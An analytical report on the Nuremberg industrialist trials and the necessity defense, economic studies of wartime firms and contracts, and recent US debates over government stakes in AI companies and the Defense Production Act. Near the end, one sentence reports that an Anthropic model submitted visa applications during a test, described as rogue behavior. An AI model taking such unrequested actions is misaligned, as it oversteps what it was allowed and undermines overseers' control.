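A government order was not a defense by itself, though it could reduce a sentence. The main Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Göring and other Nazi leaders, had said the test was "whether moral choice was in fact possible."

The defense was legally called necessity. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals* (1949) quotes the definition that the Krupp judges took from an American textbook. The defendant had to show that he acted to avoid a serious and irreparable evil, that he had no other adequate means of escape, and that the harm he did was not disproportionate to the harm he avoided. German law was stricter about the danger, which had to threaten the life or limb of the defendant or his relatives.

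The IG Farben judges added that a defendant lost the defense if he had helped bring about the order, done more than it required or acted on his own initiative. A manager who took 200 prisoners because he could not meet his quota without them might be acquitted, but he would be guilty if he asked for 200 more to expand production.

The Krupp judges also asked whether fear had changed what the defendant did. If he wanted the prisoners anyway, the threat was not his reason for taking them. This test is the most useful for a historian, because a company can face a real threat and still act for other reasons.

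### Flick's freight cars

The Flick judges accepted the defense of compulsion for four of the six defendants. They found that the state had controlled the forced-labor program so closely that managers could not effectively object to the workers it sent, and could visit the prisoners' camps only with permission from those in charge. The judges worried that refusing the defense to such men would look like "wreaking vengeance rather than administering justice," in a passage that IG Farben's lawyers later quoted.

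The judges convicted Flick and his manager Bernhard Weiss over a single transaction. With Flick's knowledge and approval, Weiss had taken active steps to get the group's Linke-Hofmann works a larger quota of freight cars, and had helped obtain a large number of Russian prisoners of war to build them. The judges found that the plan came from the plant's management, which wanted to keep the works busy and was not acting out of fear, although the plan also fit the state's aim of having every factory work at full capacity. The Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume IX* contains an extract from the ruling.

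The ruling shows that Flick went further than he had to in this case, but not that he could safely have refused forced labor at his other plants, since the judges thought his colleagues could not.

### IG Farben at Auschwitz

In November 1940 the economics ministry approved a fourth synthetic rubber factory and told IG Farben to find a site in Silesia. Otto Ambros, the board member responsible for rubber, recommended Auschwitz. The site was near coal, water, raw materials and a concentration camp, and it was out of reach of bombers from the west. The judges concluded that the camp was an important reason for the choice, though perhaps not the deciding one, and that nobody had compelled the company to build there.

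The minutes of the company's own meetings were important evidence in convicting its executives. In January 1941 planners noted that they could employ prisoners after negotiating with the SS. In March the chief engineer, Walter Dürrfeld, reported that the SS had promised him 700. By October 2,700 men were on the site, and a company committee was told that the camp's help, including 1,300 men, was "very valuable."

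Fritz ter Meer, IG Farben's technical head, said that the Auschwitz commandant, Rudolf Höss, had not wanted to send prisoners to the building site. This hurt ter Meer's defense, because if Höss was reluctant, the SS was not forcing prisoners on the company. In 1942 IG Farben built a separate camp for the prisoners at Monowitz, next to the site, with money from a committee that ter Meer chaired. They had too little food and clothing, and the SS sent most of those who could no longer work to the gas chambers at Birkenau. The judges credited the company with providing extra soup and clothes, but found that its managers knew about the abuse and that the work made the prisoners' suffering worse.

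Carl Krauch, the IG Farben executive who directed the government's chemical program, distributed forced workers among the chemical plants. In January 1944, during a dispute with another office, he wrote that his staff's "initiative" in procuring labor must not be repressed. He may have exaggerated that initiative to protect his office, but he would have had little reason to boast of it if he had been acting under compulsion.

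United States Military Tribunal VI convicted Krauch, ter Meer, Ambros, Dürrfeld and the fuel expert Heinrich Bütefisch over forced labor. Ambros and Dürrfeld each received eight years. The judges accepted the defense of necessity for the managers of IG Farben's other plants, who had known about the forced workers but, on the evidence, had made no special effort to get them. A decree of March 1942 had threatened disloyal plant managers with "most severe punishment." The judges thought the regime would have treated a "defiant refusal" as sabotage and that Hitler might have welcomed a chance to make an example of one of the company's leaders.

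They were probably right about defiant refusals, since the Gestapo had already interrogated one IG Farben executive over a mere remark. But a manager could have cooperated less without openly refusing, by expanding slowly or asking for no more prisoners than he needed, although he would have risked a penalty if his output then fell short.

One judge, Paul Hebert, dissented and would have convicted everyone except the three defendants who had not sat on the managing board. He accepted that the regime ruled by terror, but thought the executives' wishes "coincided with the governmental solution." One defendant had testified that the company did not object because it no longer had enough workers. Hebert's explanation fits the company's behavior well, but it proves less about each individual than a criminal conviction should require. Some of the managers he wanted to convict had done little that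 the judges could trace to them personally.

The convictions are compatible with Hayes's view that IG Farben built at Auschwitz partly to protect its rubber monopoly. The company was under pressure to build another plant quickly, but it had a good deal of freedom to decide where to build and which workers to use.

### Krupp's search for workers

The Krupp judges ruled a day after the IG Farben sentences and rejected the defense completely. They thought that, at worst, Alfried Krupp, the owner, would probably have lost his plant for refusing, and the other defendants their jobs. Even if the regime had sent them to a concentration camp, the judges wrote, the defendants would have been no worse off than the thousands of people they exposed to danger every day.

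The judges' main reason was the company's "ardent desire" for forced labor, and they had plenty of evidence of it:

- In September 1942 the company complained to officials in Amsterdam that many Dutch workers had not come back from leave. It asked for their return, by conscription if necessary, according to an extract in the Mazal Library.
- It sent its own recruiter to Paris that October. The number of French workers at its cast steel factory in Essen rose from 293 to 5,811 in five months.
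- In 1943 its managers proposed moving fuse production to Auschwitz after bombs damaged the plant in Essen. The company employed prisoners there until the Soviet army's advance forced it to give up the plant.
- Late in the war its personnel managers negotiated with the commandant of Buchenwald for concentration camp prisoners. They obtained 2,000 women and tried without success to get 2,000 men as well.

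Krupp officials picked 520 of the women, all of them Jewish and most between 15 and 25 years old, to work in Essen. The women received one meal a day and one blanket each, though even the SS prescribed two. After air raids destroyed their barracks, they lived in a cellar. In March 1945, as American troops approached, the company had them sent away. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission, except for a few who had escaped, nothing was known of what happened to them afterward.

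The company was sometimes harsher than the state, and compulsion cannot explain two decisions by Friedrich von Bülow, one of the defendants. He opposed removing the barbed wire around the camps for eastern workers, although the government had ordered it. He also planned a penal camp for the company, because workers it reported to the Gestapo did not always come back.

The judges also found that the defense contradicted itself, because the defendants said they had been too frightened to disobey the Gestapo but also said they had defied it to help their workers. The Mazal Library transcript records their claim that they fully supported a company doctor who did not want to carry out a Gestapo order to interfere with the pregnancies of eastern workers. The contradiction is weaker than it looks, since someone who defies the Gestapo once may be too frightened to do so another time. But the story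 about the doctor, if true, was evidence that the company could refuse an order.

Ewald Loeser was Krupp's former finance chief. The presiding judge, Hu Anderson, was convinced that Loeser had worked with the anti-Hitler underground since before he joined the company in 1937. Loeser resigned during the war over disagreements with some company policies. The Gestapo later arrested him in connection with the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler, not for leaving Krupp. His resignation is evidence that an executive could give up his post without immediate disaster, though a less prominent man might have fared worse. The court still sentenced him to seven years in prison. Anderson agreed that he was guilty but thought he had already been imprisoned long enough.

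### Testimony against company files

Much of the evidence for compulsion came from people trying to keep themselves or their colleagues out of prison. In the IG Farben case, affidavits made up 58 percent of the documents the defense submitted (2,394 of 4,102) and 18 percent of the prosecution's (419 of 2,282). The prosecution could rely much more on papers written before anyone expected a trial.

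A minute recording a company's request for 1,000 prisoners is good evidence that the company made the request, but seldom includes the reason. In a dictatorship, managers also had reason to sound more enthusiastic than they felt. The judges gave IG Farben's lawyers access to the company's captured files, so the defense could at least search them for more favorable evidence about the requests.

The prosecutors had chosen whom to charge. Gustav Krupp, Alfried's father, had led the company until 1943 but was too ill to stand trial. According to the Mazal Library transcript, a lawyer for Max Ihn, Krupp's personnel manager, complained that men who had done the same job at other companies were still working in peace. This is a good reason not to treat three companies as a representative sample of German industry, though it does not show that Ihn was innocent.

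American officials also had more reason to be lenient as they came to want West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union. But Cold War pressure alone cannot explain the verdicts, because the IG Farben and Krupp judges worked in the same city under the same pressure and reached very different results.

### What the owners gained

According to a statement in the Krupp record, now in the Mazal Library, the directors were reluctant to take Russian workers. Loeser had shown them that, given their output and cost, these workers offered no financial advantage over Germans. His calculation may well have been right, but Krupp could not get enough Germans. Forced labor allowed the company to keep its plants running and build new ones, including the Berthawerk in Silesia, where about half of the 12,000 workers in late 1944 were concentration camp prisoners.

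Companies also expected to benefit after the war. IG Farben owned and paid for its Auschwitz works and intended to run them as an ordinary business in peacetime. Krupp had tried for years to buy the Berndorf metalworks near Vienna, but the Austrian bank that owned it always refused. After Germany took over Austria in 1938, Göring gave Krupp the exclusive right to buy, and Nazi officials forced the bank to sell for less than a third of Krupp's own valuation. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Wilkins* compared the purchase to a bank robbery. The other two Krupp judges held that they had no jurisdiction over it, so the convictions do not cover some of what the company gained from Nazi conquests.

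The trials establish that these companies used the state even as they depended on it. The state controlled the supply of labor, and executives who needed workers lobbied it for more. The convictions are strong evidence against the claim that the regime simply forced industry to take part, but much weaker evidence about managers who accepted the workers sent to them and asked for nothing else.

### Krupp's property and the early releases

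The judges sentenced Alfried Krupp to 12 years in prison and ordered the confiscation of all his property. No Flick or IG Farben defendant was sentenced to lose his property. Judge Anderson agreed with the length of Krupp's prison sentence but dissented from the confiscation.

The American military governor had reviewed the sentences in all three cases by August 1949, according to a report to the Department of the Army (1949). Flick left prison in 1950. In January 1951 John McCloy, the US high commissioner in Germany, ordered Krupp's release and returned his property. He argued that confiscation was foreign to American justice and that no other convicted industrialist had suffered it.

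By then the Korean War had begun and the United States wanted West Germany to rearm, so political pressure probably influenced the releases. But McCloy's objection to the confiscation was not just a pretext, since Anderson had opposed it two years before that war. McCloy could have corrected the unequal treatment without releasing Krupp after less than half of his sentence.

The Allies required Krupp to sell his coal and steel holdings, but he put off the sale for years and never completed it. Flick sold his coal mines, invested the proceeds in companies such as the carmaker Daimler-Benz, and became one of the richest men in Germany. In 1956 ter Meer, who had served about five years of his seven-year sentence, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of IG Farben's successor companies.

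## Statistical studies of wartime firms and contracts

Prosecutors and historians have concentrated on famous companies such as IG Farben and Krupp. Economists have instead used share prices, contract totals and monthly factory reports to compare many firms or places, and the reliability of their results depends on how sound those comparisons are.

### Did ties to the Nazi party pay?

Some German businessmen supported Hitler before he took office. *Betting on Hitler*, by Ferguson and Voth, estimates what investors thought this support was worth once he was in power. It uses an event study, which compares share prices shortly before and after unexpected news. If one group of companies gains more than otherwise similar companies, the difference estimates what the news was worth to that group.

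Ferguson and Voth studied Hitler's appointment as chancellor on January 30, 1933, which remained in doubt until that morning. They collected monthly share prices for 751 companies listed in Berlin. They counted a company as connected to the Nazi Party if one of its managers or supervisory board members had given money to the party, Hitler or Göring, or had backed them politically, for instance by signing a petition that urged President Hindenburg to appoint Hitler. This definition covered 115 companies. It is broad, because a single donor could connect every company on whose board he sat.

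| | Connected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average market value, December 1932 | 42.3 million Reichsmarks | 8.4 million Reichsmarks |
| Share of total market value | 56% | 44% |
| Average return, November 1932 to January 1933 | 12% | 10% |
| Average return, January to March 1933 | 7.2% | 0.2% |

Connected companies were much larger than unconnected ones, but Ferguson and Voth find that they gained 5 to 8 percent more between January and March even when compared with unconnected companies of similar size and dividends.

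The timing supports their explanation. In the summer of 1932, when the Nazis won 37 percent of the vote and seemed about to enter the government, connected companies gained 4.9 percent more than others in one month. Talks with Hitler then collapsed, and by October these companies had lost about half of that advantage. Most of the 1933 gain came after February 10, as the arrests of Communists and the March election convinced investors that the new government would last.

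The comparison is valid only if connected companies had no other reason to gain from Hitler's appointment. Many had one, because companies that could make weapons were more likely to have party ties and would have profited from rearmament anyway. Adjusting for a list of important arms suppliers that the army drew up in 1927–28 leaves the advantage at about 8 percent. When Ferguson and Voth treat all chemical, transportation, steel and coal companies as potential suppliers, the advantage falls to 4.5 percent.

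Another of Ferguson and Voth's checks is less convincing. Companies from regions with many Communist voters were more likely to have Nazi ties, and they use this to isolate the effect of the ties. They assume that such companies had no other reason to outperform. But the government was crushing the Communist party in those same weeks, so employers in Communist strongholds could expect to benefit whether or not they had given Hitler money.

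IG Farben gave 400,000 Reichsmarks at a fundraiser at Göring's residence on February 20. Based on Ferguson and Voth's estimate, the company's Nazi ties accounted for 86 million Reichsmarks of its rise in market value, more than 200 times the gift. That figure is only an illustration, because it applies the average effect to one company. Hitler was also already chancellor when the company gave the money. However, even without the companies whose only tie was the fundraiser, connected companies had an advantage of 6.5 percent.

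Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors in early 1933 could not know that the state would later cap dividends or block private building projects. Fritz Thyssen was one of the party's earliest big donors, and in 1939 the government took everything he owned. Investors were also slow to see the danger to Jewish owners. Shares in Jewish-owned companies did not fall clearly behind other shares until after the boycott of Jewish stores in April 1933.

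Ferguson and Voth leave open how many of the ties eventually benefited the firms. Their study is good evidence that investors expected the new government to favor firms with ties to it, but it provides little evidence on whether those firms could later refuse the government anything.

### Did politics steer American war contracts?

Politicians tried to influence where war spending went. War industries paid 30 to 40 percent more an hour than others. Donald Nelson, who helped choose plant sites before he ran the War Production Board, remembered "platoons of Senators and Representatives" descending on officials. Roosevelt also faced an election in November 1944, and a few weeks beforehand betting markets still gave his opponent, Thomas Dewey, a 25 percent chance of winning.

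In *The arsenal of democracy*, Rhode, Snyder and Strumpf (2018) tested whether states received war spending because of their votes or their factories. They compared the 48 states' shares of $196 billion in supply contracts and $31 billion in new facilities, awarded between June 1940 and June 1945. If Roosevelt had been buying votes, he would have favored the states where extra spending was most likely to decide the election.

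To find those states, they simulated the 1944 election a million times, using each state's voting record since 1932. Suppose Roosevelt lost one simulation by 260 electoral votes to 271, and took 48 percent of the vote in a state with 15 electoral votes. If extra contracts could have added 6 points to his share there, he would have won the state and the presidency, so the state would count as pivotal in that simulation.

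States that were pivotal in elections did not get noticeably more money. West Virginia was often pivotal but received no unusual amount of spending, while the Deep South was never pivotal and still received contracts. Spending also did not surge before the election. It was highest in 1942, soon after Pearl Harbor, when Roosevelt was popular and least needed political help.

The number of manufacturing jobs per person in 1939 is a far better predictor of contract spending, explaining about 60 percent of the differences between states.

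The result depends on how strongly voters respond to spending, which nobody knows exactly. Rhode and colleagues think an extra $1,000 of contracts per person might have moved a state's vote by 5 or 6 points, and their estimates from opinion polls are mostly lower. Political importance predicts contracts only if the effect was more than 13 points. An effect that large is hard to believe, so the conclusion about Roosevelt's reelection looks secure.

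Neither electoral importance nor prewar manufacturing explains where new plants went. This is surprising because officials could put a new plant almost anywhere, which made it a better political favor than a contract for an existing factory. Politics did matter in some cases. Congress, for example, let the Maritime Commission give contracts to southern and western shipyards in 1938 despite their higher costs.

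Rhode and colleagues use prewar manufacturing as a measure of economic efficiency, which is their weakest assumption for judging the power of business. Michigan had many factories in 1939, and General Motors owned a lot of them. A contract for General Motors therefore fits the efficiency explanation whether an officer chose the company for its plants or because a former colleague had recommended it. The Truman Committee's charge of bias toward large companies also fits the figures, because those companies were usually in states that already had industry. Rhode and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether executives in the procurement agencies favored their own firms.

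State totals can also hide smaller favors, because a contract can be very valuable to one company without noticeably changing the total for its state. Rhode and colleagues find no link between contracts and a state's seats on the important congressional committees, but they mention a contracting scandal involving Andrew May, the Kentucky congressman who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee.

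### Where did the productivity gains come from?

Between early 1942 and the wartime peak, monthly American aircraft production grew about 3.5-fold, while working hours and factory space grew only about 2.5-fold. The planes also became much heavier. Managers and officials could both claim credit, since the government placed the orders and the companies filled them.

It is hard to tell whether large orders made a factory more productive, because the government also sent orders to factories that were already improving. In *Discussion*, a comment on an early version of the study described next, Chodorow-Reich (2021) notes that causation can run in every direction.

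Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2023) uses monthly reports from 61 American aircraft plants, which recorded the hours of work that went into the last plane each plant delivered that month. To find changes in orders that a plant's own performance had not caused, Ilzetzki relied on changes in military strategy. In August 1943, for instance, the Army Air Forces lost 60 of 376 bombers over Schweinfurt, Germany, beyond the range of escort fighters. It then wanted more escorts, so fighter plants received more orders regardless of their efficiency. Ilzetzki predicted the rise in each plant's orders from the output of the same type of aircraft at all other plants.

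He estimates that a 1 percent increase in demand raised a plant's productivity by about a third of a percent within a year. Plants that were using their buildings and machines heavily at the start gained 60 to 100 percent more than the others. He calls this "learning by necessity," because a plant with no spare capacity had to find better methods to deliver more aircraft.

Longer hours do not account for the gains. At the end of 1942, the typical plant was running at 52 percent of round-the-clock capacity, compared with around 35 percent in peacetime. Utilization fell during 1943, while output per hour was rising fast.

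Managers of the busiest plants made several changes:

- They replaced custom building with production lines and interchangeable parts. Ilzetzki considers his evidence on this suggestive, since it comes from newspapers and companies' annual reports.
- They sent more work to outside suppliers, which less busy plants did not do when demand rose.
- They tried to improve working conditions so that fewer workers quit or stayed home.

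The estimate depends on the assumption that demand for a type of aircraft affects a plant only through the plant's own orders. This assumption would be wrong if bomber plants learned from each other, or if the military bought more bombers because they were becoming easier to build. But strategy was probably the main reason for the large shifts in demand between types, and the gain remains when Ilzetzki adjusts for progress at other plants making the same type.

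The size of Ilzetzki's result depends heavily on his method. In the 2024 appendix, he reports that a simple comparison of orders and productivity gives a gain of a tenth of a percent or less. He suggests that officials sometimes steered orders away from places that were short of workers, which could have sent them to less productive plants. The extra gain at busy plants is also less certain than the average gain, because busy plants tended to be older and the statistical test becomes weak when he accounts for age. He keeps both conclusions in his 2024 article.

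Budrass, Scherner and Streb (2010), in *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing*, argue that output and productivity in Germany's aircraft industry grew much more steadily than the usual story of a sudden boom under Albert Speer suggests. Their earlier paper, *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, uses annual audits of seven firms that made up about half of the industry. The auditors worked separately from Speer's ministry, which had reason to exaggerate its achievements.

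Their main result is that changes in aircraft contracts, production and investment began years before Speer took office. The government replaced cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones in 1937, and in 1938 it told companies to concentrate on a few types of aircraft. Investment in new capacity had also begun before the war. Speer's committees therefore deserve less credit for aircraft production than they usually get.

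A fixed price gives a company a reason to cut costs. If it sells a plane for 100,000 Reichsmarks and reduces the cost of building it from 90,000 to 80,000, its profit doubles, at least until the government negotiates a lower price. The argument is weakest where it credits the change in contracts with most of the improvement, because the government also reduced the number of aircraft types and encouraged investment within the same few years, and it is difficult to say how much each change contributed.

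The American plants improved under mostly cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, so fixed prices cannot have been essential. Companies still had a profit motive under these contracts, because the government paid a fee for each plane delivered. A company with a fee of $4,000 a plane earned no more by building a plane cheaply, but it earned another $4,000 if it could build a second plane with the same workers and floor space.

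Both studies suggest that the government depended on private managers, though it did not leave production entirely to them. Officials decided how many planes they wanted and which types, and set the payment terms. Company managers and engineers rearranged the machines, found suppliers and trained the workers.

Aircraft managers did not adopt mass production unprompted. They insisted that it could not work for something as complicated as an airplane, and in peacetime they had too few orders to make it worthwhile. When the Ford executive Charles Sorensen visited a plant in San Diego, he found planes "put together as a tailor would cut and fit a suit of clothes." Aircraft companies later took advice and hired managers from the car industry. The government therefore needed people with experience of mass production, but not necessarily the people already running the aircraft companies.

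Neither study compares private managers with officials running similar plants, so neither can measure the value of private management. Rising output per worker is also a poor measure of good management in Germany, because it doesn't show whether a plant's workers were prisoners. Productivity there kept growing as companies used more forced labor, apparently because they bought machine tools that unskilled workers could operate.

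### What outlasted the war

The wartime plants affected people living near them in ways that ownership records do not show. *The Long-Run Impacts of Public Industrial Investment on Local Development* (Garin and Rothbaum, 2024) compares counties where the government paid for large plants with similar counties where it did not. Men born in the plant counties before the war earned about $1,200 (2.5 percent) more a year as adults, in 2020 dollars. Children of poorer parents gained more.

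Garin and Rothbaum attribute most of the gain to the better-paid jobs these men could get as adults, rather than to growing up in a richer place. *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?*, their 2020 draft, estimated that manufacturing employment in the plant counties rose by 30 percent and production wages by 10 percent after the war, and that both were still higher in 2000. They revised the study before its final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, so the earnings figure is safer to use.

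Equitable Growth's *Public Investment, Manufacturing Work Opportunity, and Upward Mobility in Midcentury America* describes the comparison's key assumption, that officials picked sites for short-term strategic reasons and put plants where private firms would not have built them. If officials had instead picked counties that were about to prosper anyway, the comparison would credit the plants with growth they did not cause.

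Rhode and colleagues give this assumption some support, since neither votes nor existing industry explains which states got new facilities. But officials choosing a site within a state such as Indiana could still have preferred a county with good railroads and available workers, which would have helped that county after the war too. Garin and Rothbaum reduce this problem by comparing similar counties, but they cannot eliminate it.

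The lasting average wage gain is more impressive because many wartime plants were unsuitable for peacetime production. The gain also shows that the government's investment could be worthwhile even when it sold a plant for a fraction of its cost, because workers kept part of the benefit. It does not measure the buyers' profits. *Do Place-Based Industrial Interventions Help "Left-Behind" Workers?* (Garin 2025) compares the wartime plants with other programs that tried to help particular regions, since one wartime program is a narrow basis for general advice.

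Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, traced inventions funded by research contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that started much of the atomic bomb research. They find that OSRD spending helped create technology clusters across the country, with more new high-tech firms and jobs. The effects lasted until at least the 1970s. American invention as a whole also shifted toward the technologies OSRD had funded.

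OSRD wanted results quickly, so it had good reason to hire the best researchers it could find. Places with strong universities and laboratories might have developed high-tech industries without its funding. Their existing strengths are a weaker explanation for the shift toward the technologies OSRD funded, although its officials may also have chosen subjects that were already promising.

Gross and Sampat's results suggest that the benefits spread to other firms even though OSRD's contractors often kept their patents. The results do not show whether stricter public ownership would have spread the benefits further.

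In a later paper, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat point out that people who want to copy wartime research usually invoke the Manhattan Project, although OSRD ran dozens of other programs. They think parts of OSRD's approach remain useful, especially in a crisis, but warn against generalizing too far from the war.

### Measured output, inferred power

Curtiss-Wright's refusal of the government's first offer is better evidence of its bargaining power than the number of engines its plant made, but the refusal would not appear in the plant's production statistics.

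Refusals that ended a project are even harder to find in such data. A study of output would miss the plants that German officials kept Degussa from building.

Economists could come closer to measuring power by collecting records of disputes instead of output. They would need rejected permit applications, refused orders and successive contract drafts from companies of all sizes, showing what each side first asked for and what it finally got. German ministry files and American procurement records contain some of this material. Even a complete count would leave out permits that companies never requested and orders that officials never placed because they expected the other side to refuse.

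## Arguments from the wartime record to a government AI project

Since 2024, people who want the US government to take a larger part in developing AI have often cited the Manhattan Project, but they disagree about which part of it to copy. The Army owned the bomb plants, private companies ran most of them under contract, and Congress brought atomic energy under public ownership a year after the war. Those who want the government to hire AI companies and those who want it to nationalize them can therefore both find support in the record.

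### Proposals since 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early case for a government AI project in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to far surpass human intelligence by about the end of the decade, and he thought no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies or safely control it alone. He predicted the government would be running some kind of AI project by 2027 or 2028. AI companies might work with the Defense Department as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, roughly as in the wartime contract system, so their researchers would not have to become government employees.

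Officials soon used the same comparison, and *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) gives two examples. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to win the race to advanced AI. A few months later the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called that race "Manhattan Project 2".

Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, though she finds one of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can likewise decide alone to release a dangerous model. But unlike a nuclear weapon, which kills people directly, a released model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. She cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful technology that anyone can use and improve. This is a serious problem for the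 analogy, because the Army was the only customer for plutonium and could keep all of it, whereas a government AI project would have to decide whether the public could use its models at all.

Other proposals concern who owns the companies and who profits from them. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested that every leading AI company give the government 5 percent of its equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

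The journalist Spencer Ackerman would go much further. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs, and that the state should take their companies without compensation. He wrote it partly because readers had mistaken an earlier column for a bailout proposal, and one had pointed out that France paid its industrialists enormous sums for the companies it nationalized in the 1980s. The US Constitution would also require the government to compensate the companies' owners.

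Adam Thierer opposes all of these ideas in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit sharing "soft" nationalization. He argues that under either, officials would choose which companies and technical approaches deserved support, and competition would suffer. He prefers broad taxes or regulations that apply to everyone.

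The wartime record supports Thierer only in part. Procurement officers did favor large companies, as he would expect. But Alcoa lost its aluminum monopoly because the government owned the new plants and could sell them to competitors. Thierer's category of soft nationalization is also very broad, since it includes proposals that would divide control of a company in quite different ways.

| Proposal | Title | Management | Income |
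|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts with AI companies | Companies keep it, though the government may own project facilities | Companies | Companies, through prices or fees |
| 5 percent stake | Existing owners keep almost all of it | Companies | Existing owners keep almost all of it |
| 50 percent stake | Divided equally | Depends on voting rights | Divided equally |
| Confiscation | Government | Government, or managers it hires | Government |

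### Equity stakes and model reviews

The government has recently bought stakes in several companies, but public reports do not yet show one in a leading AI developer. American Affairs notes that Trump ordered plans for a sovereign wealth fund in February 2025. That July, the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of preferred stock in MP Materials, which mines rare earths. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years, as the German government did for IG Farben's gasoline in 1933. In August, the government agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in exchange for grants it had already awarded, and did not ask for a seat on the board.

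On June 5, 2026, Trump said the government might also take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026). "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters. Five days later he said he would invite 12 or 15 executives to discuss "giving back something to the public."

By early July OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation of $852 billion. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), describes the stakes as a cut Trump was demanding in return for not attacking the companies. He also asks how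 the money would reach the public and who would bear the loss if AI shares fell.

Masnick may be right about the pressure, and the press reports he quotes describe OpenAI as trying to defuse it. But the offer was also shrewd, because if all of OpenAI's competitors gave up 5 percent too, none would gain an advantage over it. The executives Hayes studied in Germany likewise paid partly out of fear and partly because they saw something to gain.

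A small stake without a board seat would give the government income but very little say over what a company builds. It could also give officials a financial reason to favor companies the government partly owned. American Affairs recommends that professional staff negotiate such deals on standard terms and under independent oversight, because Jesse Jones's personal bargaining in 1941 delayed production and helped Alcoa.

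The government has meanwhile gained influence over when companies release new models. Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) stresses the order's provisions for defending government networks, while Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes its voluntary framework for companies that develop "covered frontier models." The order asks these companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before its release, according to Cameron's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026). By the end of June the White House was pushing for limits on the latest models, and Combs' *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026)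 reported mounting criticism.

Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House would show the details of its review framework only to companies that might take part. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the framework a licensing system that is voluntary in name only and that Congress has not explicitly authorized. Whether that description is fair depends on what happens to a company that declines, which is hard for outsiders to judge while the framework is secret.

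The administration still says it prefers cooperation. When AI executives came to the White House on September 29, the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). The executives signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and model reviews, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). Trump then announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that within ten days the force was telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products, after an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during a test.

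Roosevelt's first production agencies also had to rely mostly on persuasion, and they failed largely because they could not give orders. The new task force may be in a stronger position, because AI companies know that the government has other ways to hurt them.

Some technology executives have also joined the government part-time. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four as lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's chief product officer.

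### What the Defense Production Act permits

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to mobilize industry for the Korean War. It let four of the Act's seven titles expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the remaining three.

| Part of the Act | Status | Possible use with an AI developer |
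|---|---|---|
| Title I: priority orders, compulsory contracts, allocation | In force | Make it serve the military first, and perhaps accept a contract it does not want |
| Title II: requisition of property | Expired in 1953 | None |
| Title III: loans, loan guarantees, purchases, subsidies | In force | Help pay for computing capacity |
| Titles IV to VI: prices and wages, labor disputes, consumer and real estate credit | Expired in 1953 | None |
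| Title VII: information gathering, voluntary agreements, a reserve of executives | In force | Require reports on safety tests, or call up volunteers from the industry |

Ackerman calls the Act the "lever of victory" for confiscation, but the power best suited to his purpose expired more than 70 years ago.

Title I still gives the president a good deal of power over a company that keeps its property. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that Title I contains several powers of very different strength. The government regularly uses the mildest, which puts its orders ahead of other customers' and would require an AI company to provide its usual service to the military first. The president can also require a company to accept a contract and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defense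 requires. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War but has seldom used the allocation power since, so nobody knows how far courts would let the government take it.

The Act is also temporary. Congress has renewed it at least 53 times, and it lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. It was due to expire on September 30, 2026. In August, a draft stopgap spending bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the stopgap became law in September and funds the government until December 11, so the extension probably ends then too.

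Before 2026, the government had used the Defense Production Act on AI developers only to gather information. An order by President Biden required them to report on their training and safety tests. In *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, Boak (2024) wrote that the reporting was about to begin. Trump later rescinded the order.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic was much more serious. The Pentagon had agreed to a $200 million contract that barred the military from using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In January 2026, after reports that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told procurement officials to write new terms into all AI contracts, according to the American Security Project. The new terms would let the military use the models for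 any lawful purpose. On February 24 Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company agreed by that Friday.

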